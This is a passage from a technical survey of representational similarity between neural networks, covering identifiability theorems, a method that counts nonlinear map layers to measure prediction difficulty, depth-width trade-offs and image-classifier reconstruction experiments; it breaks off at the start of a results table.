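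Roeder and colleagues also checked how close real training comes to this ideal. In a simulation with 18 classes and a two-unit last layer, the mean canonical correlation between two networks rose to about 1, the maximum, after about 4,000 training steps. They then trained networks to match patches from the top and bottom of the same small photograph, and the correlation between separately trained networks rose with training time, the amount of data and the number of hidden units. They also compared the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last hidden layers were much more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers were. The theorem applies to the last layer, but this comparison tests it only loosely because the four models differ in width and don't assign the same probabilities as one another.

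### Outputs that are only nearly equal

Two trained networks never have exactly the same outputs, so the theorem is useful only if nearly equal outputs imply a nearly linear relation. Whether they do depends on what "nearly equal" means.

The usual measure of how much two models' output distributions differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average amount by which the first model's log-probabilities exceed the second's, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Standard training minimizes the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model's, up to an additive constant. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two networks can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while their last layers are far from linearly related.

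In the two-unit version of Nielsen and colleagues' construction, the weight vectors $g(y)$ point in different directions around a circle, and the activations for each class cluster around that class's vector. The second network has the same clusters in a different order around the circle, chosen so that no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other. If the weight vectors are long, both networks assign almost all the probability to the same label on every input, and they differ only in which wrong labels come second or third. As Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

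KL divergence gives almost no weight to labels that have very low probability under the first model, but the proof by Roeder and colleagues relies on the log-ratio between the probabilities of every pair of labels. For example, an image network shown a photograph of a cat might give "spaceship" a probability a million or a billion times lower than "cat". The difference barely affects the KL divergence, but it changes the activations.

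Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement in two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The networks had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was 0.55, so equal performance is not enough to make two networks linearly related. The example does not show that nearly equal outputs are also insufficient, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1. Their last layers also had only two units, which left little room for ten clusters.

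In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved a guarantee for a stricter measure, the mean squared difference $d^2$ between the two networks' logits, after centring them across labels. For last layers with $m$ units,

$$\text{mean canonical correlation} \ge 1 - \frac{d^2}{m\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the variance of the first network's logits along the weakest of the $m$ directions in which they vary. A small KL divergence does limit $d^2$ if both networks give every label a probability of at least $\tau$, but only through the factor $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million, and the limit is useless in practice.

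The difference shows up in distillation, which trains a student network to copy a teacher's outputs. On synthetic bird images, students that minimized KL divergence classified the birds slightly better than their teachers (93% against 91%), but their mean canonical correlation with the teachers was only 0.42. A linear probe for attributes such as crest colour was 92% accurate on the teachers and 6% accurate on these students, and guessing would give 3%. Students trained to match the logits had a correlation of 0.99, and the probe was 72–75% accurate on them. The networks' last layers had only ten units, and nobody has repeated the comparison on large language models.

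Ordinary training with a KL-type loss still often produces linearly similar networks, so something besides the loss must make this similarity more likely. Width may be one factor, since wider networks had more similar outputs and last layers in the 2025 paper's simulations.

### Earlier layers

The argument from equal outputs covers only the last hidden layer because the path from any earlier layer to the logits is nonlinear. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends it to earlier layers by assuming that the later layers preserve distances. If two such networks have the same outputs, any two inputs must be the same distance apart in both networks' earlier layers, so those layers match up to a rotation, reflection or shift. If the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of up to $1+L$, the mismatch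 is at most proportional to $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$.

An ordinary ReLU network may not satisfy this condition for any useful $L$, because ReLU turns all negative values into zero. Nelson and colleagues therefore tested the idea on networks with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a factor $\alpha$ instead. For three such layers, the bound on stretching is $1/\alpha^3$, which is 8 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and grows without bound as $\alpha$ approaches zero. In pairs of networks trained to reconstruct handwritten digits, less distortion was associated with a smaller mismatch.

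Nelson and colleagues also measured existing models. For two copies of the small language model Pythia-160M trained from different random seeds, the best linear map left an average error of 13% of the diameter of the activation space, compared with 22% for the best reordering of units. They call the linear alignment of such models excellent, but the linear error was only 4–5% for two pairs of masked autoencoders (image networks trained to fill in missing patches). The theorem of Roeder and colleagues applies more directly to the language models, so their larger error is a reminder that trained models are far from having equal outputs.

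### When a linear relation forces units to match

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi base their argument on the nonlinear function itself. They compare layers just before ReLU. Let $z$ be the weighted sums, including constants, that enter the ReLUs of one layer in network A. Weak alignment then means that network B's sums are $E(z)$, where $E$ is a linear map plus a constant, and loses no information. Weak alignment at one layer does not imply strong alignment, the unit-by-unit match, since $E$ could mix all the units. Yamins and Nayebi proved that weak alignment at two adjacent layers does imply strong alignment if the task uses the ReLUs.

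The next layer of A computes $\Phi_A(z) = W\rho(z) + b$, where $\rho$ is ReLU. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so $\Phi_A$ has a kink wherever one of the $z_j$ crosses zero and is linear everywhere else. The next layer of B has its kinks wherever one of the sums $E(z)_i$ crosses zero. If a linear map $E_{\text{next}}$ also relates the next layers, then

$$\Phi_B(E(z)) = E_{\text{next}}(\Phi_A(z)).$$

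Crossing $z_j = 0$ changes the slope of $\Phi_A$ by a multiple of the $j$-th column of $W$. Because $E_{\text{next}}$ loses no information, it keeps this change nonzero. It also can't create a kink where there was none, so the two sides must have kinks in the same places. For every unit $j$ of A, there is therefore a unit $i$ of B whose sum is zero exactly where $z_j$ is zero. Two linear functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other, so units $i$ and $j$ match up to scale.

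Suppose A's sums are $z_1$ and $z_2$ and B's are $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$. A linear map relates these layers perfectly. But B's next layer has a kink at $z = (1,1)$, where $z_1 - z_2$ crosses zero, and A's next layer is smooth there, so no linear map can compute B's next layer from A's.

The proof requires units to be "used", meaning that inputs from the task fall on both sides of the unit's zero point and the next layer gives the unit a nonzero weight. A ReLU whose input is always positive doesn't count, because it passes that input through unchanged. Yamins and Nayebi define the difficulty of a task, for a given layer, as the smallest number of used units with which any network of the same design can reach a given loss. If a task needs at least 300 used units in a layer of 1,000, the theorem guarantees a match for at least 30% of the layer's units. For an easy task, the guarantee may cover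 almost no units. A second version of the theorem allows approximate linear maps and subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of their errors.

Transformers are partly an exception. Their sublayers add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, and no ReLU acts on the stream's individual units. Yamins and Nayebi found that units inside the feed-forward sublayers should match between networks, but units in the residual stream need not, even though the streams can still be linearly related. This favours comparing residual streams with linear maps rather than unit by unit.

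### From the last layer to earlier ones

Two adjacent linear relations are a lot to assume. Yamins and Nayebi therefore also proved a result, which they call zippering, that needs a linear relation only at a late layer. Suppose a linear map turns that layer of A into the same layer of B. Applying the map to A's formula for the layer gives a second formula for B's layer:

$$b + \sum_j v_j\,\rho(g_j(x)) = \tilde b + \sum_i \tilde v_i\,\rho(\tilde g_i(x)).$$

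The functions $g_j$ and $\tilde g_i$ are the sums that enter the ReLUs one layer earlier in the two networks. If the result determines these functions up to reordering and rescaling, then the earlier layers match unit by unit. This match is also a linear relation, so the same argument applies to the layer before that, and so on towards the input.

It is difficult to prove that the functions are unique. They aren't if a network has redundant units or a block of layers that together leave their input unchanged. Yamins and Nayebi exclude redundancy by assuming that the networks are minimal, which roughly means that a layer's units all compute distinguishable functions. They show that for minimal networks, any remaining exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights.

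It is unclear how closely trained networks fit these assumptions. Gradient descent doesn't pick weights at random, so it could still end up in a set of zero volume. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect this but leave the question open. They argue, partly from the continued improvement of larger language models, that real networks use a good share of their units. But the image classifier that kept nearly all its accuracy with 25 of a layer's 512 directions seems far from minimal. Errors may also grow going back through the layers. The approximate version of the theorem multiplies the squared error by a constant for every layer, and nobody has calculated these constants for a real network. If each layer doubled the error, ten layers would multiply its square by about a million.

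*Contravariance Theory* cites evidence from image classifiers trained from different random seeds. Linear maps predict one network's activations from another's accurately before each ReLU and much less accurately after it, but prediction recovers at the next layer's sums. This suggests that each linear step brings the networks back together. But if every unit matched one in the other network up to a positive scale factor, ReLU would preserve the match and the score would not drop. The drop therefore suggests that strong alignment is far from complete in these networks. A reported R² can also depend heavily on whether the researcher recorded activations before or after the ReLU.

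### The same function with different hidden layers

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, asked how much the hidden layers of two networks can differ when the networks compute the same function. They studied linear networks with two layers of weights, $\hat y = W_2W_1x$, for which they could describe every solution that minimizes training error.

If the hidden layer undergoes an invertible linear change that $W_2$ undoes, the new layer is still linearly related to the old one. But a hidden layer can also carry information about inputs that don't matter to the task, as long as $W_2$ gives that information zero weight or cancels it. This information can't be predicted from the activations of a network that lacks it.

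Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent inputs with variance 1. Network A has output $x_1$ and hidden activations $(x_1, 0)$. Network B has the same output but hidden activations $(x_1, 3x_2)$. A predicts B with an R² of 0.1, because $3x_2$ accounts for 90% of B's variance. Network C has output $x_2$ and hidden activations $(3x_1, x_2)$. B and C predict each other perfectly, although they compute unrelated functions.

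Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They randomly varied networks' weights while keeping the error constant, then fitted linear maps between the hidden layers. R² was slightly higher on average for pairs with the same function, but it depended mainly on whether the source and target carried irrelevant information. To show how freely hidden activations can vary, they took a task about a hierarchy of items and found an optimal solution whose hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant.

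They then looked for a requirement that would remove the freedom. Good performance on new data doesn't, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs, because both depend only on the product $W_2W_1$. Robustness to noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is, up to constants,

$$\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2,$$

where the columns of $X$ are here the training inputs. The first term is the total squared hidden activity. It matters because an error in a readout weight does damage in proportion to the activation it multiplies. In the example, noise in the readout weights adds ten times as much squared error to B as to A. The solutions that minimize this loss carry no irrelevant information, and for a given task their hidden layers are identical up to a rotation or reflection, so they predict each other perfectly.

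Two robust networks that compute the same function will be linearly related, but so will two robust networks that compute different functions of the same input directions. A high R² therefore still doesn't prove that two networks compute the same function.

Nonlinear networks can also have different hidden layers but the same outputs. Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks on handwritten digits and then changed their hidden layers without changing their outputs, for example by adding units with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing ones. Noise in the weights increased error faster in networks with added, duplicated or rescaled units than in the originals, although the increase was smaller for duplicated units because their noise partly averaged out.

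### Which solutions training reaches

These results are compatible because each positive theorem excludes the irrelevant content that makes A a poor predictor of B. Under the diversity condition, every direction of the last layer affects the probability of some label. The theory of Yamins and Nayebi doesn't count a unit with no outgoing weights as used. In linear networks, weight noise penalizes the extra activity. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which solutions training reaches, which is an empirical question.

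There is some reason to expect training to favour the simpler solutions. Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent seems to be biased towards solutions with small norms, and explicit penalties on large weights also favour such solutions. Their digit classifiers started from small weights and learned hidden layers that reflected the task. This does not show that large networks discard everything irrelevant to their task, and little may be irrelevant to a task as broad as predicting text.

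Extra copies of a unit in the source network can change CKA a great deal, but they leave the R² of an unrestricted linear map unchanged. Theiss, Braun and colleagues studied this kind of redundancy in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026). Building on their work, *Contravariance Theory* separates the table of similarities between inputs into a core that the task determines and a remainder that depends on arbitrary choices, such as how many copies of a unit the layer contains.

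When a linear map fails, the theorems don't show how complicated a successful map must be. In the rearranged clusters of Nielsen and colleagues, each network's activations are a nonlinear function of the other's, so a map with enough nonlinear layers could recover one from the other, but in the linear example no map could recover $x_2$ from network A.

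## Counting nonlinear layers as a measure of prediction difficulty

If no linear map predicts the target's activations from the source's, a nonlinear map might. The more complicated that map has to be, the harder the prediction. Liang and colleagues knew of no standard way to measure this complexity, so they counted the map's nonlinear layers. A linear map can only form weighted sums of the source's activations. Each nonlinear layer computes something other than these sums, so it adds computation that the source network has not done. Linear layers don't count, because several in a row are equivalent to one linear map.

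A part of the target has order $k$ if the map reconstructs it through $k$ nonlinear layers. At order 0 the map is linear, which Liang and colleagues treat as the strictest agreement between two networks. Since $k$ only approximates difficulty, a part of order 2 isn't necessarily twice as hard to predict as a part of order 1.

### One network with a branch for each order

Liang and colleagues do not train a separate map for each order. They train one network $g$ with branches of different depths. Let $x$ be the source's activations and $x^*$ the target's, both rescaled to zero mean and unit variance. If $K$ is the highest order, the network has $K+1$ blocks, and the calculation starts with the deepest:

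$$h^{(K)} = W^{(K)}x,$$

$$h^{(k)} = W^{(k)}\Big[x + p^{(k+1)}\,\text{ReLU}\big(\Sigma_{(k+1)}^{-1/2}h^{(k+1)}\big)\Big], \qquad k = K-1,\dots,0.$$

Each $W^{(k)}$ is a trained weight matrix with no bias term. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma_{(k+1)}$ holds the variances of the units in $h^{(k+1)}$, so multiplying by $\Sigma_{(k+1)}^{-1/2}$ scales every unit to a variance of 1 before the ReLU. The trained scalar $p^{(k+1)}$ sets how strongly the deeper block contributes. The last result, $h^{(0)}$, is the prediction $g(x)$.

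With $K=2$, the source enters the network three times. One copy enters at $W^{(0)}$ and passes through no ReLU, another enters at $W^{(1)}$ and passes through one, and the last enters at $W^{(2)}$ and passes through two.

Training minimizes

$$\lVert g(x)-x^*\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p^{(k)}\big)^2.$$

The second term is needed because a deep branch can also carry linear content. Two ReLU units can pass a number on unchanged, since $\text{ReLU}(z)-\text{ReLU}(-z)=z$, so without a penalty, training could put the linearly predictable part of the target in any branch. The second term adds no penalty for content in the order-0 branch, which has no factor $p$, but does for content in every other branch. The penalty is larger for the order-2 branch than for the order-1 branch because order-2 content needs both $p^{(1)}$ and $p^{(2)}$ to be nonzero. The rescaling by $\Sigma$ prevents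 training from avoiding the penalty by shrinking $p^{(k+1)}$ and enlarging $W^{(k+1)}$ to compensate.

The final step splits the target into $K+2$ parts:

$$x^* = x^{(0)} + x^{(1)} + \dots + x^{(K)} + x^{\Delta},$$

where $x^{\Delta}$ is the residual. The difficulty is that the ReLU of a sum is not the sum of the ReLUs. For example, $\text{ReLU}(3-5)$ is 0, but $\text{ReLU}(3)+\text{ReLU}(-5)$ is 3. Liang and colleagues therefore record, for each input, which ReLUs are on and which are off. Let $A^{(k)}$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each ReLU that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Multiplying by this recorded matrix gives the same result as the ReLU, and it does distribute over sums. For $K=2$ the parts are

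$$x^{(0)} = W^{(0)}x, \qquad x^{(1)} = W^{(0)}p^{(1)}A^{(1)}\Sigma_{(1)}^{-1/2}W^{(1)}x,$$

$$x^{(2)} = W^{(0)}p^{(1)}A^{(1)}\Sigma_{(1)}^{-1/2}W^{(1)}\,p^{(2)}A^{(2)}\Sigma_{(2)}^{-1/2}W^{(2)}x.$$

These terms add up exactly to $g(x)$, but their labels are only approximate. Whether a ReLU in $A^{(1)}$ is active depends on all of its inputs, including the output of the deeper block, so a map with one nonlinear layer might not be able to compute $x^{(1)}$. The term $x^{(0)}$ is linear in the source but need not be the best linear prediction of the target, because $W^{(0)}$ is trained jointly with the other branches.

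### A worked example

Suppose the source has one unit, $x$, with a standard normal distribution, and the target is $|x|$. Leave out the penalty and the rescaling of the target for now. The two quantities are uncorrelated, because $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely and have the same absolute value. The best linear prediction is therefore the average of $|x|$, and the linear R² is 0. One nonlinear layer is enough for an exact reconstruction:

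$$|x| = x + 2\,\text{ReLU}(-x).$$

This gives $3+0$ when $x=3$ and $-3+6$ when $x=-3$. The network above computes the same function when $K=1$, $W^{(1)}=-1$, $W^{(0)}=1$ and $p^{(1)}=2$.

The order-0 part is $x$, with variance 1. The order-1 part is $2\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$, with variance 1.36. Both are much larger than the variance of the target, 0.36, because the parts have a covariance of $-1$ and largely cancel:

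$$1 + 1.36 + 2\cdot(-1) = 0.36.$$

So the order-0 part has almost three times the variance of the target, even though a linear map explains none of the target's variance. The variances of the parts are therefore not shares of variance explained. This matters because Liang and colleagues report variances of this kind for image classifiers. A safer method is to fit a separate map at each depth and compare R². In this example, R² would rise from 0 with a linear map to 1 with one nonlinear layer.

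The penalty can make the mismatch worse. With $\lambda=0.1$ in this example, the best $p^{(1)}$ falls from 2 to about 1.6, the reconstruction is no longer exact, and the variance of the order-0 part rises from 1 to about 1.4. If $\lambda$ is above 0.5, the best $p^{(1)}$ is 0 and the whole target is left in the residual. Liang and colleagues used $\lambda=0.1$ for most networks but 8 for AlexNet, an early and relatively shallow image classifier, because they considered many of its features noisy. A given $\lambda$ has less effect in a real layer, where the squared error is summed over many units. Even so, comparing the orders found for AlexNet with those found for the other networks is risky.

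In the opposite direction, R² stays at 0 however many layers the map has, because the sign of $x$ is lost, as it was with $x^2-1$. Liang and colleagues assume that the parts two networks share can be reconstructed from each other, but here the reconstruction works in only one direction, so an order applies to only one direction of prediction.

The example also happens to suit a network without constants. If $W^{(k)}$ has no constants, doubling the source doubles the prediction. With a one-unit source, the prediction is then limited to two straight lines that meet at zero, so the network can't approximate $x^2$ at any depth. This probably matters less in a wide layer, where a sum over many ReLU units may be nearly constant and can replace the missing constant.

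### Depth trades against width

A single nonlinear layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy, which *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (2019) describes as a classical result. If the map can be arbitrarily wide and some error is allowed, however small, every continuous relation has order 0 or 1, so higher orders exist only because the width is limited.

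A function from Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, makes the trade-off exact. The tent map rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1:

$$T(x) = \begin{cases}2x & \text{if } 0\le x\le \tfrac12,\\ 2(1-x) & \text{if } \tfrac12\le x\le 1.\end{cases}$$

On $[0,1]$, the tent map $T$ equals $2\,\text{ReLU}(x)-4\,\text{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$, which is one layer of two units. Applying $T$ twice gives two tents side by side, and applying it three times gives four tents, made of eight straight pieces.

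Suppose the source is $x$ and the target is $T(T(T(x)))$. Three layers of 2 units compute the target by applying $T$ once per layer. A single layer can also do it, as

$$8\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 16\,\text{ReLU}(x-\tfrac18) + 16\,\text{ReLU}(x-\tfrac28) - \dots - 16\,\text{ReLU}(x-\tfrac78).$$

This takes 8 units, one to set the first slope and seven to reverse it. If each layer is limited to 4 units, two layers are necessary and sufficient. The same target therefore has order 3, 2 or 1 when the map's layers are limited to 2, 4 or 8 units, respectively.

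The gap grows quickly because adding piecewise linear functions only adds up their pieces, whereas feeding one into another can multiply them. Ten applications of $T$ take 20 units in ten layers, or 1,024 units in one. Telgarsky used this to prove a theorem about classifying $2^k$ points on a line whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. A network with 2 units in each of $2k$ layers labels every point correctly. Any network with $l$ layers and at most $2^{(k-3)/l-1}$ units per layer gets at least a sixth of them wrong.

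This gives some support for counting layers, because a map of realistic width cannot express some relations without depth. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) cites a more general bound, under which the number of linear pieces grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. However, these results concern what networks can express at best, and nobody has shown that the relation between two trained networks resembles a tent map.

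In the method of Liang and colleagues, every hidden layer must have as many units as the source, because the formula adds each hidden layer's output to $x$. A wider source therefore makes the map more powerful at every order. If network A has 2,000 units and network B has 200, the map from A to B has hidden layers ten times as wide as the map from B to A. A lower order from A to B than from B to A could then reflect the width of the map as much as anything about the networks.

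The type of layer also matters. For convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, Liang and colleagues can make each $W^{(k)}$ a convolution. A convolution only combines values from neighbouring positions, so it can't reproduce a shuffling of the positions in the target, although an unrestricted linear map could, because shuffling is a linear change.

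The boundary between order 0 and the higher orders is much firmer, because widening a linear map's intermediate layers never makes it nonlinear. If the best unrestricted linear map fails on plenty of held-out inputs, the relation is not linear. Whether it counts as order 1 or order 3 depends on the width of the intermediate layers.

### Maps that exist and maps that training finds

If the source gives every input different activations, a perfect map to any target exists. The map pairs the source's activations for each input with the target's activations for that input. The target could be a network trained on an unrelated task, or a table of random numbers.

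On a finite set of inputs, one nonlinear layer can reproduce any target activations exactly. If a weighted sum of source units has a different value on each of the $n$ inputs, a function of that sum can match a target unit by joining $n$ points with straight lines, which needs $n-1$ ReLU units. The same ReLU units work for every target unit, so a map with 9,999 of them in one layer can reproduce any target on 10,000 photographs. That map would be useless on new photographs, so an order, like a linear R², must be measured on held-out inputs.

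Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a related theorem about comparing a network with an algorithm. To test whether a network carries out a given algorithm, researchers fit an invertible map from a layer's activations to new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. They then swap those coordinates between two inputs and check whether the network's output changes as it would in the algorithm. The theorem is that if the map may be any invertible function, a perfect one exists for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, given a few technical conditions. The main condition is again that every layer keeps different inputs apart, which Sutter and colleagues show is almost certain for transformers with random starting weights, if rounding is ignored.

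They also point out that the theorem doesn't establish whether training can find such a map from limited data, or whether the map would work on new inputs. Their experiments suggest that the number of layers is informative when a map has to be learned from data. For a language model with 410 million parameters and a task about who gives what to whom, they fitted maps with one, two, four and eight nonlinear layers, all with the same hidden width. The eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of the model's training, including the start. One- and two-layer maps became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. At a fixed width, the number of layers needed fell as the model learned the task, as a useful measure of difficulty should. In a smaller network, the accuracy of a one-layer map rose with its hidden width, so the trade-off from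 the tent map also appears in practice.

A map can also fail even when the layer contains the information. In the same study, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm whose only variable is a copy of the first part of the input. A map with ten nonlinear layers and a hidden width of 16 stayed at about 50%. Further experiments indicated that the layer did contain the information but the map was too small to extract it. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the failure that the order was above ten.

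Too little data can also make a target practically impossible to learn, even when it is simple to compute. A network needs only 20 units to apply the tent map ten times, but the result goes up and down 512 times between 0 and 1. No ordinary training procedure could learn that pattern from 500 inputs.

If a deeper map trained without a penalty does worse than a shallower one on the inputs used to fit it, training has failed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves that the best possible R² never falls when the family of allowed maps grows. The families in the network of Liang and colleagues are nested, because setting the deepest $p$ to zero turns a map of order $K$ into one of order $K-1$. If the deeper map does worse only on held-out inputs, it has probably overfitted. If it does no better on either set, the cause remains open, because the same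 kind of residual appears whether the source lacks the information, the relation needs a larger map, or training failed to find a map that exists.

### Counting layers from the input

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs*, tested how much the width matters in practice. Their group shares members with Liang and colleagues' group, and they count layers in a similar way but start from the input image. A part of a layer's activations has order $l$ if a network with $l$ nonlinear layers can compute it from the image but a network with $l-1$ cannot.

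They trained separate copying networks with 4, 7, 13, 25, 49 and 97 ReLU layers to reproduce the same target layer. Subtracting the output of the next shallower network from that of a given copying network leaves the part that the extra layers contribute. This avoids the large cancelling parts of the $|x|$ example. In that example, a linear map would predict a constant, and a map with one nonlinear layer would then add all of the target's variance.

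To vary the difficulty, Ren and colleagues made networks with random weights and 0, 2, 8, 26 or 80 ReLU layers, and trained other networks to reproduce their outputs on small photographs. The networks trained to copy deeper random networks generally had more of their variance in the high orders. For the 26-layer task, Ren and colleagues repeated the measurement with copying networks of several widths. The distribution over orders was similar each time, which they took as evidence that the method is trustworthy.

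The test is a reasonable but partial answer to the worry about width. It shows that the profile is stable over a range of widths used in practice, while universal approximation allows impractically large ones. But the test covers only one task and one set of images, and the stability might also come from training, if gradient descent makes poor use of the additional units.

In theory, a layer that a network computes with $D$ nonlinear layers has no content above order $D$. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, a copying network with $D$ layers doesn't learn all of that content, so the method assigns some of it too high an order. They therefore use the profile only to compare networks measured with the same copying networks. In the width test, the target network had 19 ReLU layers. The part assigned to the 25-layer copying network covers orders 14 to 25, so some of it could be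 correctly assigned. At the standard width, anything assigned to the 49- and 97-layer copying networks must have come from imperfect training.

A feature's order, if counted in nonlinear layers from the image, also describes only one network. Two networks could each need 20 layers to compute a feature from pixels, and a linear map could still predict it in either network from the other's activations, because the source network has already computed it.

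### Measuring the size of the map

Since layers can be exchanged for units, another approach is to measure the whole map instead of counting layers. *Towards Theoretical Analysis of Transformation Complexity of ReLU DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022) measures the variety of linear maps that a network uses. For a single input, every ReLU is either on or off, and with these states fixed, the network is a linear map. The measure is the entropy of the on/off pattern over all inputs, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the pattern. A linear network has an entropy of 0. More layers don't guarantee more nonlinear computation by this measure. In plain stacks of layers, deeper networks sometimes had a lower entropy than shallower ones, and in networks with shortcut connections, the entropy levelled off as layers were added.

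The paper applies this to whole networks, but it is easy to work out for the three maps that compute $T(T(T(x)))$, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Map | Nonlinear layers | Weights and constants | Entropy of on/off states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units in each of three layers | 3 | 19 | 3 bits |
| 4 units, then 2 | 2 | 21 | 3 bits |
| 8 units in one layer | 1 | 25 | 3 bits |

The entropy is the same in each case because each map divides the inputs into the same eight equal pieces. However, a direct estimate of the entropy from $n$ inputs cannot exceed $\log_2 n$, or about 13 bits for 10,000 inputs. In a wide map, every input may have its own pattern, and the estimate then equals this maximum whatever the map computes.

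The deep map has slightly fewer weights and constants than the one-layer map here, and far fewer for ten applications of $T$ (61 against 3,073). But the number of weights can greatly overstate how complicated a map is. If the target is a shuffled copy of a source with 1,000 units, the linear map has a million weights, nearly all of them zero. Specifying the shuffle takes only about 8,500 bits, whereas a million unrelated weights stored at 16 bits each would take 16 million. Both of these linear maps have order 0, while the map for $|x|$ has order 1 even though it takes only a handful of numbers.

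*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) accordingly measures complexity as the number of bits needed to transmit a map's parameters, which makes maps of different types comparable. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, add the bits needed to correct the map's errors. They worked with labels, but the idea carries over to activations. If the errors follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the total length is, up to a constant,

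$$L = L(\text{map}) + \frac{\lVert Y-g(X)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2\ln 2}.$$

An additional layer is then worth adding only if it reduces the error by more bits than are needed to describe the layer. Liang and colleagues' loss has the same form, a squared error plus a penalty on the map, but the penalty applies only to the $K$ numbers $p^{(k)}$ and not to the weight matrices, which hold nearly all of the map's capacity.

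Voita and Titov's other method, the online code, splits the inputs into blocks, predicts each block with a map trained on the earlier ones, and adds up the errors in bits. The code includes no description of the map. A relation that can be learned from a few inputs has a short code. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), online codes usually give much tighter estimates than codes that describe the weights explicitly.

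The online code measures how hard it is to find a map, while the number of layers is closer to a measure of how hard it is to run one. The two can differ greatly, as they do for encryption. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) note in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that an encrypted message has all the Shannon information of the original. Decoding it is a short calculation with the key, but learning to decode it from examples without the key is infeasible.

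Xu and colleagues define information relative to a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors. Let $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ be the lowest average value of $-\log f[x](y)$ that any predictor $f$ in the family achieves, where $f[x](y)$ is the probability density it gives to the true $y$ after seeing $x$. Let $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ be the same without access to $x$. Subtracting $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ from $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ gives the usable information, written $I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)$.

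For linear maps with normal errors of a suitable fixed variance, this quantity equals the linear R² times the total variance of the target. If each family in a series $\mathcal V_0\subset\mathcal V_1\subset\dots$ has one more nonlinear layer than the one before, the gain $I_{\mathcal V_k}-I_{\mathcal V_{k-1}}$ defines the order-$k$ part more cleanly than the variance of a branch does. This definition still depends on the chosen width. Larger families also need more data, because the error bound that Xu and colleagues prove for their estimate grows with the richness of the family.

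Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, avoid training deep maps by using the layers that a network already has. They fit a linear probe for a feature $z$ at each of the network's $n$ layers and define its complexity as

$$1 - \frac1n\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_{\mathcal V}(f_\ell(x)\to z),$$

where $f_\ell(x)$ holds the activations of layer $\ell$. A feature that is linearly readable from the first layers on, such as a patch of colour, gets a low value. One that becomes readable only near the end, such as an ear, gets a high value. This assumes that every layer presents the feature as well as a network of that depth could. If a layer instead prepares the feature in a form that only later layers can decode, the measure overstates the complexity.

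Each of these measures depends on a choice of width, code for the weights, training procedure or family of predictors that the two networks don't determine. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends plotting accuracy against complexity and comparing whole curves. For two networks, the curve would show held-out R² for maps of increasing size, starting with the linear one. A large jump at the first small nonlinear map would suggest that the source holds the target's information in a slightly different form. A slow rise as the maps grow would suggest that the map is performing much of the target network's computation.

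## Reconstruction experiments with image classifiers

When Liang and colleagues tried their method on real image classifiers, the maps had up to two nonlinear layers, but these contributed little. Successful reconstructions were mostly linear, and when the linear part failed badly, the nonlinear layers recovered little of what it missed.

The classifiers, all standard designs at the time, included AlexNet, VGG-16, which is a plain stack of 16 layers, and three ResNets of 18, 34 and 50 layers, in which shortcut connections carry activations past groups of layers. Liang and colleagues trained them on photographs of 200 bird species, 120 dog breeds and the 20 object classes in the Pascal VOC 2012 dataset, with every photograph cropped to the object.

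### Same design, different starting weights

The most direct measurement compares networks of the same design, trained on the same bird photographs but from different random starting weights. For each pair, Liang and colleagues reconstructed a layer of one network from the same layer of the other and measured the variance of each part of the target. In conv5-3, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the variances were 0.88 for order 0, 0.03 for order 1, 0.004 for order 2 and 0.22 for the residual.

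The table gives the parts as percentages of their sum. Its last column comes from a second experiment, in which the two networks trained on different halves of the photographs.

| Layer | Order 0 | Orders 1 and 2 | Residual | Residual with different photographs |
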